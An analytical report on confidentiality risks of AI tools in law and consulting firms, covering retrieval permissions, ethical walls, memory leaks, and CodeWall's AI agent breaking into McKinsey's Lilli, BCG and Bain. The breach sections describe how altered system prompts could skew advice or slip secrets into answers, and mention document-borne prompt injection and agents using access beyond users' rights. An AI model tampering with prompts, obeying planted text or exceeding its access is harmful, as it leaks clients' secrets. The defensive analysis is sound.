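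Retraining without the documents does give that guarantee. If only one client's files went into an adapter, the firm can delete the adapter and every copy of it. If several clients share one, the firm has to retrain it on the remaining files. In the *AdapterSwap* experiments, retraining a single adapter was up to 80 times more efficient than retuning on the whole collection.

Combined adapters lose much of that advantage. If a firm had trained one for every combination of ten matters, each matter would appear in 2^9 = 512 of them, and the firm would have to replace or delete all 512 to remove one client's matter. It would also have to deal with any model trained on the tuned model's answers, since facts can pass from one model to the other.

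### A test that could settle it

A convincing test would use realistic matters with invented secrets. Researchers could write files for two rival bidders, with prices, weak points and negotiating habits that appear nowhere else, and mix them with a firm's ordinary documents. They could then compare an untuned model, a model tuned on all the files, separate adapters, and a single model trained to respect roles. People from each deal team would try to learn the other bidder's secrets through both ordinary work and deliberate attacks.

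The researchers should count correct hints and paraphrases as well as copied text, and compare them with what people could guess from the untuned model. Halfway through, they should add a new barrier and remove one client, then check whether anything remains. The test also has to be large, because even if 3,000 independent attempts produced no leak, the true rate could be about one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence.

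Such a test could show that role training is good enough to prevent accidents among staff who are all allowed to see the files anyway. It would be harder to use the test to justify sharing one tuned model between two rival clients, because a court applying the Prince Jefri standard of no real risk might well treat a small but measurable leak rate as a real risk. Separate adapters could meet that standard more easily if the test found no leaks and the firm could prove which documents were used to train each adapter.

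## Can document search and AI agents respect barriers between clients?

A firm can keep client files out of a model's weights and still let the model read them through retrieval. The files stay in a store where each document has its own access control list, so the platform can check a lawyer's permissions each time they ask a question. An information barrier could therefore work in an AI tool much as it does in the document system. How well it works depends on details users rarely see, such as how often the platform updates its copy of the permissions.

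### From a file to an answer

Suppose a firm advises two rival bidders for the same manufacturer, and a lawyer on team A asks the platform what the manufacturer might be worth. Permission-aware retrieval handles her question in five steps.

1. Splitting. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts each document into passages of a few paragraphs. A 40-page valuation for team B's client might become 80 passages.
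2. Indexing. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it with the document's access control list. All 80 passages carry the mark "team B only".
3. Checking the user. When the lawyer asks her question, the platform looks up her identity, her groups and the matter she has chosen.
4. Searching. The platform compares her question only with passages she may read, and ranks those by relevance.
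5. Passing on. The best few passages go to the model together with her question.

The model can't reveal team B's valuation because it never receives it, however she words the question.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the rule as two conditions. The platform may use a document d to answer a query q from a user u only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the minimum relevance and P is the firm's permission policy. Ordinary search software applies only the first condition.

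Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested document search with and without permission checks on 300 invented documents, divided equally among finance, engineering and legal groups. They asked 300 questions aimed at another group's documents. Without the checks, 98 to 100 per cent of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage. With them, none did, and 90 attempts to trick the system also failed. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to each search, too little for users to notice.

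However, every test document had one owner and a correct label. A firm's files include misfiled contracts and memos about several clients, and even an exact label check gives the wrong answer when the label is incorrect.

Some designs let a language model decide who may see what. In *ARBITER* (2025), such a system decided correctly 85 per cent of the time. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, cites a confidentiality filter that caught only about 74 per cent of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about. That is a serious weakness for a firm with secret deals, because a lawyer who has never heard of a project can't name it. Exact checks are the better foundation, provided someone keeps the labels accurate.

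### Filtering before or after the search

A platform can also search the whole store first and then remove the passages the user is not allowed to read. This is easier to build, but it gives worse answers. If the search finds ten passages and the user is allowed to read 30 per cent of the store, about three will be left, while a platform that filters first can return ten.

The loss grows quickly as permissions get narrower. The table assumes that a passage's relevance is unrelated to whether the user may read it.

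| Share of the store the user may read | Passages left out of ten, on average | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 3 | 3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 | 35 per cent |
| 1.2 per cent | 0.12 | 89 per cent |

The last row describes a lawyer who may open 60,000 of a firm's five million documents. She would probably do better than that in practice, since she mostly asks about her own matters, but the problem is real. When Arceo and Narsing filtered after the search, nothing leaked, but the tool was useless in a large store. It found all the passages it should have in a store of 100 passages, but only 0.2 per cent of them in a store of 50,000.

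Filtering afterwards is also less safe, because forbidden passages have already left the store and one faulty filter can let them reach the model. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated typical faults in such filters and found leaks in two of 1,000 searches. They found none when the database itself enforced the permissions. At two leaks per 1,000 searches, a firm whose staff ran 50,000 searches a day would have 100 leaks a day. However, the researchers chose the faults themselves, so their results don't predict the leak rate at a real firm.

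The strictest arrangement is a separate index for each sensitive matter, so that searches elsewhere in the firm can't reach it. A document that belongs to three matters then needs three copies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after the search "insufficient alone". Its main example combines all three methods by filtering on stored permissions first, checking the results again before they reach the model, and keeping the most restricted class of documents in its own index. A professional firm could sensibly copy this, with separate indexes for takeovers and criminal investigations.

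### A barrier raised at ten o'clock

Suppose the platform copies permissions from the document system into its search index at 02:00 every night. If the firm discovers a conflict and raises a barrier at 10:00, the document system closes the files at once, but they stay open in the index until 02:00 the next morning. The risk may be greatest during those 16 hours, because the staff concerned have just learned that there is something to look for.

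Nightly copying is still used because updating labels can be slow. If the barrier covers 1,000 documents with 50 passages each, the software may have to rewrite 50,000 labels. It can avoid most of that work by labelling passages with a group's name and changing only who belongs to the group. Budigi and Sirigiri instead keep the documents, their permissions and the search index in one database, so that all three change together. They concede that one such database isn't enough for a very large organisation.

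The second check can remedy this with less work. The platform can search quickly with last night's permissions, then check the ten passages it found against the document system's current permissions before it passes any of them on. This requires ten live checks instead of five million. In the reverse case, where a lawyer has gained access but the index hasn't been updated, the lawyer only gets incomplete answers for a few hours.

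### Old permissions and a much better search

All these checks enforce the permissions a firm has recorded, which may be much broader than anyone intended, a problem called oversharing. For example, a partner might have shared a folder with "everyone" in 2016 because one colleague couldn't open it, and nobody changed it back. Oversharing did little harm while files were hard to find. If an employee needed two minutes to open and skim each file, looking through 1,000 of them would take more than 33 hours. An AI search takes seconds, and it can turn up overshared files even when the employee isn't looking for them.

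In a December 2026 TikTok comedy sketch, an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job will end in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains why security specialists took it seriously. Copilot shows users only material they have permission to view, but many can view far more than their employer realises. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells software for policing AI agents, told John that older permission systems relied on friction to deter nosy people, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

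Bargury also said the company had seen many such leaks, but gave no number. Most of the other evidence is similarly loose. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot, 73 per cent of them because it might bring up confidential information from inside the organisation. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, and the figures measure concern about leaks rather than how often they occur. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond (2026), an independent writer on Microsoft's office software, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering".

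If a firm leaves ordinary matters open to all staff, an AI search tool, like a tuned model, can bring one client's facts into work for that client's competitor without breaking any recorded rule. If the firm closed every matter by default, lawyers would lose access to much of the archive that made the tool attractive, so the firm would also need a smaller shared collection of documents that clients have agreed to let it reuse.

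### The emails Copilot should have skipped

Firms can add a second layer of protection by labelling sensitive documents and blocking the AI tool from processing them, but these controls can fail. According to John, Microsoft acknowledged in February 2026 that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to block this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January and quotes Microsoft's advisory as saying that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing such messages. Microsoft has since fixed the fault. TechInformed notes that copies of the incident notices don't give the number of customers or emails affected.

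The emails were in the users' own folders, so the fault didn't by itself show anyone information they couldn't already read. It could still have caused trouble for a law firm whose client had refused the use of AI. If the firm relied on the confidential label to respect that refusal, Copilot would have processed the client's text against the client's instructions, even though only the client's own lawyer saw the summary. The fault also occurred even though administrators had chosen the correct settings, so firms have good reason to test such controls with dummy emails rather than trust the settings page.

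Labels have other limits. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control that would keep sensitive files out of answers from Cowork, another Microsoft AI tool, even if nobody had labelled them, but Microsoft doesn't expect to release it before January 2027. A label such as "highly confidential" also doesn't show which client's secrets a document contains. Both bidders' files would carry the same label, so labels can't replace a barrier between teams A and B.

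### Checking the recipients too

People other than the person who asks a question may read the answer. Bhatt and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who proposed the rule for tuned models, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. A normal permission check covers only Alice, so the assistant could include a figure from a file that only she may open, and she might send the draft without noticing the figure.

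They want the platform to check every participant's permissions before any text reaches the model. Suppose Alice can open 1,200 files on a deal and Bob, a colleague on another team, can open 250 of them. The assistant may use only those 250 when it drafts Alice's reply to Bob. If she copies in Charlie, who can open 40 of the 250, it may use only those 40. For a shared document, the platform has to check everyone who can read it. When useful material fails the check, an assistant that only writes drafts can ask Alice for explicit consent to include it, but an agent that sends emails on its own has to leave it out.

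Hostile text in a document can also make an assistant leak data. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a related flaw, which Microsoft has fixed. The recipient check also limits this danger, because material that Bob isn't allowed to see never enters the draft.

The rule works better when lawyers write to colleagues than when they write to clients and opponents. Much of a lawyer's work is using confidential files to write for outsiders. A letter demanding payment, for example, draws on the client's private records. The debtor has no account in the firm's document system, so the strict rule would leave the assistant with nothing to work from. The lawyer would have to give consent almost every time, and people who click "agree" 30 times a day soon stop reading. A firm could reserve the warning for unusual cases, such as a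 draft that draws on a different client's matter. This would be a weaker safeguard than the Microsoft researchers propose, but lawyers might read the warnings.

### Chats, summaries and saved memory

A permission check during a search doesn't cover text the system has already retrieved. If the lawyer on team A shares a chat with a colleague, the colleague also receives the passages in it. If she moves to the other side of a barrier halfway through a long conversation, the model still receives the earlier passages with each new question, unless the platform rechecks the whole conversation at every turn.

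Access to summaries is harder to control because they look like new documents. A cautious rule is that only people who may open every source may open the summary. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may open a comparison of the two. Microsoft has applied a similar idea to labels since July 2026. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, shows that a file Copilot generates takes the highest sensitivity label among its sources. This helps with secrecy levels, but the label doesn't record which client's barrier applies.

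Permissions can also change after someone has written the summary. *ClawMMU* (2026) proposes giving each source a counter that starts at zero and storing a copy of the counter with anything made from that source. If a summary draws on a valuation whose counter is 0 and the owner later withdraws the valuation, the valuation's counter rises to 1. The next time the agent tries to use the summary, the system refuses because the two numbers don't match. Nobody has to track down every copy in caches and indexes. The method suits a document withdrawn from everybody, but a barrier closes files to some people and leaves them open to others, so the firm would also need to check each user's permissions against the summary's list of sources.

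Many AI tools now save notes from past conversations and reuse them later, a feature usually called memory. Memory is convenient for a lawyer with a single client, but with several clients it risks bringing one client's information into another's work. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether five memory systems for agents stopped using a record after it was withdrawn. Two of them returned the withdrawn record in all 81 scenarios and ranked it above its replacement. The records were company policies rather than client secrets, but a system that keeps using withdrawn policies would probably also keep using a client's information after it should have stopped.

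*GateMem* (2026) tests a setting closer to a professional firm. It contains 91 long stories about places, including offices, where many people share one assistant, and 2,218 test questions. It measures how often the assistant gave useful answers (U), leaked information to someone who shouldn't have it (A), and failed to forget what a user had asked it to delete (F). The overall score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F), so an assistant that succeeded 90 per cent of the time on each measure would score only 0.73. None of the methods tested did well on all three. In many cases, the model itself had to apply the access rules, so the results are better evidence about that approach than about exact checks. Newer models may do better than the ones in the study, which included GPT-5.4.

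*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites another benchmark in which privacy violations from saved memory accumulated as a model did more tasks. For now, a firm with rival clients is probably safest if it switches off memory shared across matters and keeps a separate memory for each matter, with the same permissions as that matter's files.

### Agents with more access than their users

An agent needs its own login to search files, and firms may give it broad access so that it works for everyone. If that login can open all five million documents and the platform checks only the agent's permissions, a trainee who is allowed to open 10,000 documents can reach the rest by asking the agent. Arceo and Narsing list this among the main weaknesses of current systems. As with Fraunhofer's project software, each request should include the user's identity, so that the agent can read only documents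 that both it and the user are allowed to open.

Software must also use the identity it receives to control access. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined a memory service shared by several groups of agents. The service identified each agent correctly, but when an agent requested a record by its reference number, the service checked only that the record belonged to the same tenant (the space assigned to one customer) and returned another group's data. A firm's practice groups would normally all be in one tenant, so a fault like this would expose records across the firm's internal barriers, and a test that looked only for leaks between customers would miss it.

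Even the user's own permissions may be too broad for an agent. A partner may properly have access to two competitors' matters and keep them apart by remembering which is which. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, March 2026) argues that an agent won't keep them apart on its own and will use whatever it has. Pereyra co-founded Harvey, which sells an AI platform to law firms. He would confine each agent to one matter and make it skip any document whose status it can't confirm, whereas older document systems often open the file and log the event for later review. He also notes that an associate might read 30 to 50 documents a day, which a supervisor can check, while an agent reads hundreds in minutes.

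This is sound advice, though Pereyra overstates the law. He writes that carrying an agent's context across a barrier contaminates the new work, and that this is "unambiguously" the answer under current ethics rules, but he cites no ruling. It is still an open question whether an agent breaches confidentiality by opening a forbidden file without disclosing its contents to anyone.

### Connecting document systems to AI tools

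Most large law firms already record their barriers in specialist software. iManage and NetDocuments store the documents and control who may open them. Intapp's product Walls manages the barriers, and Intapp says more than 70 of the 100 highest-earning American law firms use it. When it announced a partnership with Harvey in February 2026, Intapp said these controls had historically not extended to AI platforms, which left compliance to users' "self-policing".

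Client documents now reach an AI tool in three main ways.

| Route | Permission check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Live connection to the document system | At every request | The text still reaches the AI tool and its model |
| Copy made through an integration | When a user brings the document in | A later barrier may not reach the copy |
| Direct upload from a laptop | None by the document system | A colleague can pass on a file the user couldn't open |

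The newest approach is a live connection between the AI tool and the document system. In May 2026 iManage released a server based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI tools to data. The company says all access through the server follows users' permissions and existing barriers, and is logged. Legal IT Insider's *iManage unveils open protocol* reports that documents stay in place and the AI keeps no copy of its own. But whether the AI keeps a copy depends on the tool being connected. Anthropic's *iManage Work*, the page for connecting Claude to the system, lists downloading a document among the available functions, and iManage advises customers to ask their AI vendors what data leaves the system and how they handle it.

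Paschke, who writes for the data-governance company ActiveNav, points out that the other two routes remain open. Harvey and its competitor Legora can import documents from iManage, which checks permissions during the import, but the copies then follow the AI platform's own rules. A user can also upload up to 100,000 documents from a laptop to a single Harvey vault. Paschke adds that iManage plans to extend its barrier policies to agents, but that this feature was not yet generally available in mid-2026. Thomson Reuters (2026) also lets customers sync iManage documents into its legal tools and plans to add MCP alongside syncing.

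NetDocuments seems to be moving in the same direction. Sacra's *DMS as AI Gatekeeper* describes NetDocuments' May 2026 launch of a "legal context graph" across hundreds of millions of records. Such a graph would need a permission check on every link as well as every document, because a link between a client and a takeover target can reveal the deal.

The connection between Intapp and Harvey, released on 23 July 2026, shows that a vendor's claims can differ widely from its instructions. In the launch post, Harvey (2026) says it blocks a resource when it can't confirm access, and that the firm's barriers govern shared spaces, workflows and playbooks. Harvey's setup guide, *Setting Up Intapp Walls for AI (For Admins)* (2026), explains that enforcement is off until an administrator turns on two switches. The first stops users outside a barrier from seeing or receiving anything marked with that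 matter, but marking remains optional. The second requires users to add a matter before they share a chat, a vault or a review table. Users can still share spaces, agents and playbooks without adding a matter, according to a Harvey help page (2026).

Harvey's release note *Ethical Walls* (2026) adds that changes to a barrier usually arrive within minutes, which is far better than overnight. It also says that barriers apply only when a user shares something. So if a colleague emails a lawyer a file from the wrong side of a barrier and she uploads it to a private chat, this feature wouldn't stop her. These limits don't make the integration a bad product, but a firm that buys it should turn on both switches, require a matter number for everything, and treat direct uploads as a separate problem.

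### Measuring leaks in a working firm

The experiments described here used invented documents, and the vendors mostly offer assurances. Intapp's sales article *The three hidden gaps in your ethical walls* describes a hypothetical agent that reaches a barred matter within two weeks of being introduced. No firm seems to have published how often its AI tools carry information from one matter to another. That figure would be more useful than any argument in deciding whether permission-aware search is good enough for rival clients.

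A firm could measure most leaks between clients from its own logs. *AGL-1* (2026) proposes that each log entry record the user, the source documents, the decision to allow or deny access, and the reason for that decision. With such a log, the firm could compare every passage retrieved in a month with the permissions in the document system when it was retrieved. If 5,000 staff each ran ten searches a day, they would run a million searches in 20 working days. Finding no leaks in that month would suggest, at 95 per cent confidence, a true rate below about three per million searches, assuming the searches were independent.

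Oversharing wouldn't show up in the logs, because the search would look proper. To measure it, the firm could take a random sample of 2,000 passages that users received from matters they didn't work on, and ask the partners in charge whether the users should have seen them. If the partners said no for 40 of them, the firm would know that about 2 per cent of such passages were overshared and that better search software wouldn't fix the problem.

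To check saved memory and summaries, the firm could adapt the invented-secrets test proposed for tuned models. Testers would use chats and agents on two dummy matters for a few weeks, then the firm would raise a barrier between the matters and see which invented facts still appear on the wrong side. The firm should take the same measurements on its ordinary document search, since staff could find things they shouldn't before AI arrived. If the AI platform leaked no more than the ordinary search, the case for keeping it away from client files would be much weaker.

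The main obstacle is that a firm that finds leaks may have to tell the affected clients. Few firms will want to go first, but a regulator or professional insurer could make it easier by collecting results from several firms and publishing them without names.

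## Does a central platform put more client data at risk?

Even if a firm stops its AI tools from carrying facts between matters, an outsider can still steal those facts. A central platform could make the theft much larger, because an intruder may find the whole firm's chats, search index and assistants in one place. But it could also make a break-in less likely, since one well-staffed team would have only one system to defend.

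The best-known evidence comes from CodeWall, the start-up whose AI agent broke into McKinsey's Lilli. In March and April 2026, it published accounts of break-ins at three strategy consultancies: McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee. Because CodeWall sells automated security testing, it had a commercial reason to report large numbers, while the consultancies had a commercial reason to play them down.

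### What the agent reached at McKinsey

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent started with no login and no inside knowledge of Lilli. Some parts of the system didn't require a login, and one of them handled database commands unsafely. Within two hours, according to CodeWall, the agent could read and change the whole database that staff were using. Price told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model use, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

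| What CodeWall says the agent could reach | Number |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as readable text | 46.5 million |
| Document passages that Lilli searches | 3.68 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| Workspaces | 94,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Configurations containing system prompts and model settings | 95 |

There were nearly seven assistants for every account, far more than a central team could review one by one.

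The file count is the most doubtful figure. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the company stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall stressed in its post that the file names were sensitive and that they gave a download address to anyone who knew where to look. An intruder with only the names might learn that a deal exists, but not its price.

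McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data, according to its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026). Someone could still have accessed the data undetected, because the flaw had existed for a long time and how much the investigators could establish about earlier visitors depends on how far back McKinsey's logs went. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, overstates the finding by saying that no client data was compromised.

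In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, the security commentator Kiledjian distinguishes between data an intruder could reach, data the intruder opened and data the intruder copied. CodeWall's account is mostly about data that could be reached and McKinsey's about data that was opened, so both could be true. Kiledjian thinks the flaw was probably real, but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its totals, which may be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. Price says McKinsey's staff read and amended CodeWall's post before it appeared. That makes badly wrong numbers less likely, though it doesn't mean McKinsey endorsed them.

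McKinsey responded quickly. CodeWall found the flaw on 28 February, reported it on 1 March and confirmed on 2 March that McKinsey had closed the unprotected entry points. CodeWall published its findings on 9 March, which Kiledjian considers too soon for a full check of whether anyone else had used the flaw. He also doubts that McKinsey's policy on reporting security flaws allowed an outsider to explore a live database.

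### BCG's data warehouse and Bain's Pyxis

CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* concerns a large store of data for analysts. On 12 March, the day it began looking, CodeWall's agent found a tool on the public internet that let anyone run database queries without logging in. The tool gave access to 3.17 trillion rows, mostly data about people's jobs, pay and purchases that BCG had licensed from other companies. The agent could also change the data, which could have affected the advice BCG based on it.

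CodeWall alerted BCG that day and sent the full evidence on 14 March, and BCG fixed the problem the same day. BCG declined to comment for the post. According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), an automated summary of a Financial Times report, BCG's position is that it fixed the flaw within hours and that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data.

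That is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's claim that the agent found the names of 399 BCG data specialists, matched to the consulting cases they were working on. A client planning a takeover might care more about that list than about the trillions of rows, since the choice of specialists can suggest what the client is planning. Apart from the list, the BCG case is weak evidence about AI platforms, because the exposed system was mainly a database of purchased information.

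Bain's Pyxis is closer to the kind of platform a professional firm might build. OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026) reports that part of Bain's private equity practice uses Pyxis to assess companies, and its chatbot helps users analyse billions of consumer purchases collected by an outside supplier. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that the agent got its first login after 18 minutes, using a name and password left in the website's public code. It then found a way into the database, which held 159 billion rows of purchase data and 9,989 conversations with the chatbot.

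Some of those conversations came from Bain's clients, including food brands asking about each other. One employee asked how many customers a company had lost to a competitor. CodeWall also found that an intruder could create new accounts to keep access after Bain changed the password. It reported the problem on 17 March. Bain changed the password the next day and finished the repairs on 19 March. CodeWall published its findings on 13 April.

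AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code* reports that Bain disputed CodeWall's description of the platform and of the scale of the problem. According to Rankiteo's summary, Bain also says that Pyxis runs separately from its core client systems and stores no proprietary data. This defence is reasonable for the purchase records, which came from a supplier, but weaker for the chats. If a pizza chain asks which rival is taking its customers, that rival would learn something useful from seeing the question, even when the answer comes from data anyone could buy.

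CodeWall presents the series as three successes out of three. This doesn't show how often its agent would succeed against consultancies in general, because CodeWall chose the targets and its posts don't say whether the agent failed elsewhere. The posts do suggest that a large security budget doesn't prevent simple mistakes.

### Why editable system prompts matter

CodeWall says McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the database that CodeWall's agent could change, so editing one prompt could have altered every later answer that used it. CodeWall doesn't report changing any prompts.

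Suppose a firm's valuation assistant has instructions to use a discount rate of 10 per cent. It values a company that earns £10 million a year indefinitely at £10 million ÷ 0.10 = £100 million. If an intruder changes the rate to 9 per cent, the valuation rises to about £111 million. The answer would still look sensible and cite the right documents, and a client who relied on it might bid about £11 million too much.

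Confidential information could get out the same way, without the intruder having to download anything. CodeWall gives the example of instructions that make the AI slip internal information into its answers, which a consultant then pastes into an email to an outsider.

Separate permission checks would still stop users from opening unauthorized files, unless the intruder could also edit the permission records. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo advises firms not to store prompts, retrieval rules or access-control data as ordinary database entries that an application can freely change.

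CodeWall claims that an altered prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a database can record changes and a firm can keep earlier versions. But even a firm with perfect records would have to find the work the altered prompt had affected. CodeWall says Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month, so a change to a prompt used in every request could affect about 115,000 requests in a week. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends that after any break-in, firms ask whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its answers.

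### Were these ordinary web-security failures?

D'Angelo, whose company sells testing for AI systems, and Kiledjian both describe the Lilli case as mainly a conventional security failure. The other two cases were also mainly conventional failures. The agent found missing login checks, a password in public code and unsafe handling of database commands. It didn't have to trick a language model, and a firm could make the same mistakes in a website for paying invoices.

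They are right about how the agent got in, so the three cases don't show that AI platforms are easier to break into than other software. But an invoice website doesn't normally hold millions of questions about clients' plans, copies of passages from the firm's research, or instructions that shape its advice. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* makes a similar point, that an old kind of flaw can have new consequences.

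Firms can reduce those consequences without giving up a central platform. The simplest step is to keep fewer chats. If each of Lilli's 500,000 monthly prompts received one answer, a month of use would create about a million messages. Deleting chats after 30 days would then have left roughly 2 per cent of the 46.5 million messages. Firms can also store files, chats and prompts in separate systems with different logins. If the person close to McKinsey was right about the files, separate storage kept their contents out of reach.

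A $20 break-in also weakens the case for spreading data across small systems. Such systems used to be partly protected because few skilled attackers would spend a week on one. With cheap agents, an attacker can try hundreds of them, including an AI tool that one practice group set up and forgot.

### Phone calls to four Canadian law firms

Thieves can also get in by tricking an employee. *Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked* (Bressler, 2026) quotes The Globe and Mail's account of a series of thefts in October 2026. Callers posed as the firms' own IT staff, often through Microsoft Teams, and offered help with an expired password or an urgent update. At least seven employees at four of Canada's best-known law firms gave them access to internal files.

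| Firm | Accounts the callers got into | What the firm or a source says they reached |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy Tétrault | Four | Files that include client information; a source says 31,000 |
| Bennett Jones | Two | Reports on revenue from clients and, for some clients, general descriptions of the work |
| Davies | One | Information from that account |
| Borden Ladner Gervais | Unclear | Certain files, including files related to clients |

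The thieves reportedly got in through the phone calls, and the reports don't mention an AI platform. If all 31,000 files at McCarthy Tétrault came through the four accounts, the thieves took an average of 7,750 through each. Running the firm's AI on its own machines wouldn't have prevented this, because the callers wanted employees' access rather than an AI provider's data.

Bennett Jones said the thieves did not get into its document management or accounting systems. This suggests that keeping systems separate can limit a theft, but the thieves still took information stored elsewhere. A general description of a mandate might reveal that a client is preparing to sell a division, and a revenue report might show a sudden rise in fees that suggests the same.

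Some of those affected weren't clients. Balakrishnan (2026), in *Scammers are infiltrating Bay Street with social engineering*, interviewed the owner of a small law firm. On 3 November, a large firm the owner hadn't worked with in years notified them that the theft had exposed their address and bank details. McCarthy Tétrault had begun telling affected clients on 25 October, three days after the theft.

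Similar thefts have hit firms elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Jones Day Law Firm Says Hackers Accessed Some Clients’ Data* (2026) reports a phishing attack in which an intruder reached old files belonging to 10 clients. eSecurity Planet's *Baker McKenzie, Troutman* (2026) describes separate attacks on two other firms that together affected nearly 90,000 people. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says in an alert that such campaigns have relied heavily on deceiving people since mid-2025 and target staff logins and cloud services rather than software flaws.

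A central AI platform could make this kind of theft worse. A thief with a lawyer's login would normally have to open folders and guess which files mattered, but could ask an AI tool to list every unannounced deal the lawyer is allowed to see. The lawyer's permissions would still limit what the thief could find, so a firm that had left most of its matters open to everyone at the firm would lose the most. But the platform could require a second proof of identity before an unusually broad search, and a central team would need to build that check only once.

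### One large target or fifty small ones

Suppose a firm has 100,000 matters. It can put them all on one AI platform, or divide them among fifty independent systems with 2,000 matters each. The central team is better at security, so its platform has a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, while each small system has a 3 per cent chance. In either case, a breach exposes every matter in the affected system.

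The average number of matters exposed per year is

One platform: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

Fifty systems: 50 × 0.03 × 2,000 = 3,000

The chance that at least one of the fifty systems has a breach is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 per cent.

| | One platform | Fifty systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average matters exposed per year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1 per cent | 78 per cent |
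| Matters exposed by one breach | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of exposing more than 10,000 matters in a year | 1 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

A client with a single matter should prefer the central platform, where that matter has a 1 per cent chance of exposure instead of 3 per cent. The firm's partners might prefer fifty separate systems. They would have to apologise to some clients in most years, but the firm would probably survive, whereas a breach of the central platform would be rare but would require them to write to every client at once.

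The central platform has the lower average only because of the assumed breach rates. If both kinds of system had a 3 per cent chance of a breach each year, each arrangement would expose an average of 3,000 matters a year. If the central platform's size attracted more attackers and raised its chance to 4 per cent, its average would be 4,000. Nobody seems to have published actual breach rates for professional firms' AI platforms.

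The fifty systems may not be independent either. The Canadian callers used the same trick on several firms within days, and CodeWall's agent applied what it had learned at McKinsey to the other two consultancies. Within a single firm, all fifty systems might use the same login service. If that service had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a failure that exposed all of them, the average would rise to 0.01 × 100,000 + 0.99 × 3,000 = 3,970 matters, and the firm could again lose everything at once.

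Shared software also puts court data at risk. CBA National Magazine's *Ontario Courts’ case management system hacked* (2026) reports a breach that may have exposed sealed information and sensitive personal data.

A firm can also divide the central platform internally. Suppose it has ten compartments of 10,000 matters, each with its own encryption keys and administrators, and three-quarters of breaches stay within one compartment. The average loss is then 0.01 × (0.75 × 10,000 + 0.25 × 100,000) = 325 matters a year, and the chance of losing all 100,000 falls to 0.25 per cent. The firm would keep one security team and one set of rules. Searches across compartments would be less convenient because they would need several sets of keys, but a firm with rival clients should restrict many of those searches anyway.

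### AI tools the firm hasn't approved

Staff can create another set of scattered systems by using AI accounts that the firm doesn't know about. Access Legal's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of fee earners (solicitors, legal executives and paralegals) admitted using unapproved AI tools for client work. The research company Censuswide ran the survey in April 2026 for Access Legal, which sells software to law firms and recommends approved tools as part of the solution.

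The survey covered only 100 practitioners, so even with a perfectly random sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69 per cent. A solicitor can also use a tool for client work without entering client information, for example by asking for a clearer way to explain a general rule. The 2025 figure Cook cites, that 8.5 per cent of employees' prompts contained sensitive data, is closer to what a firm needs to know, although it isn't specific to law firms.

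Access Legal also surveyed 100 law firm leaders, and 68 per cent said they had full visibility of AI use at their firm. The company treats this as proof that many leaders don't know what their staff are doing. That may be true, but if the leaders and practitioners came from different firms, some of the leaders could have been right about their own firms.

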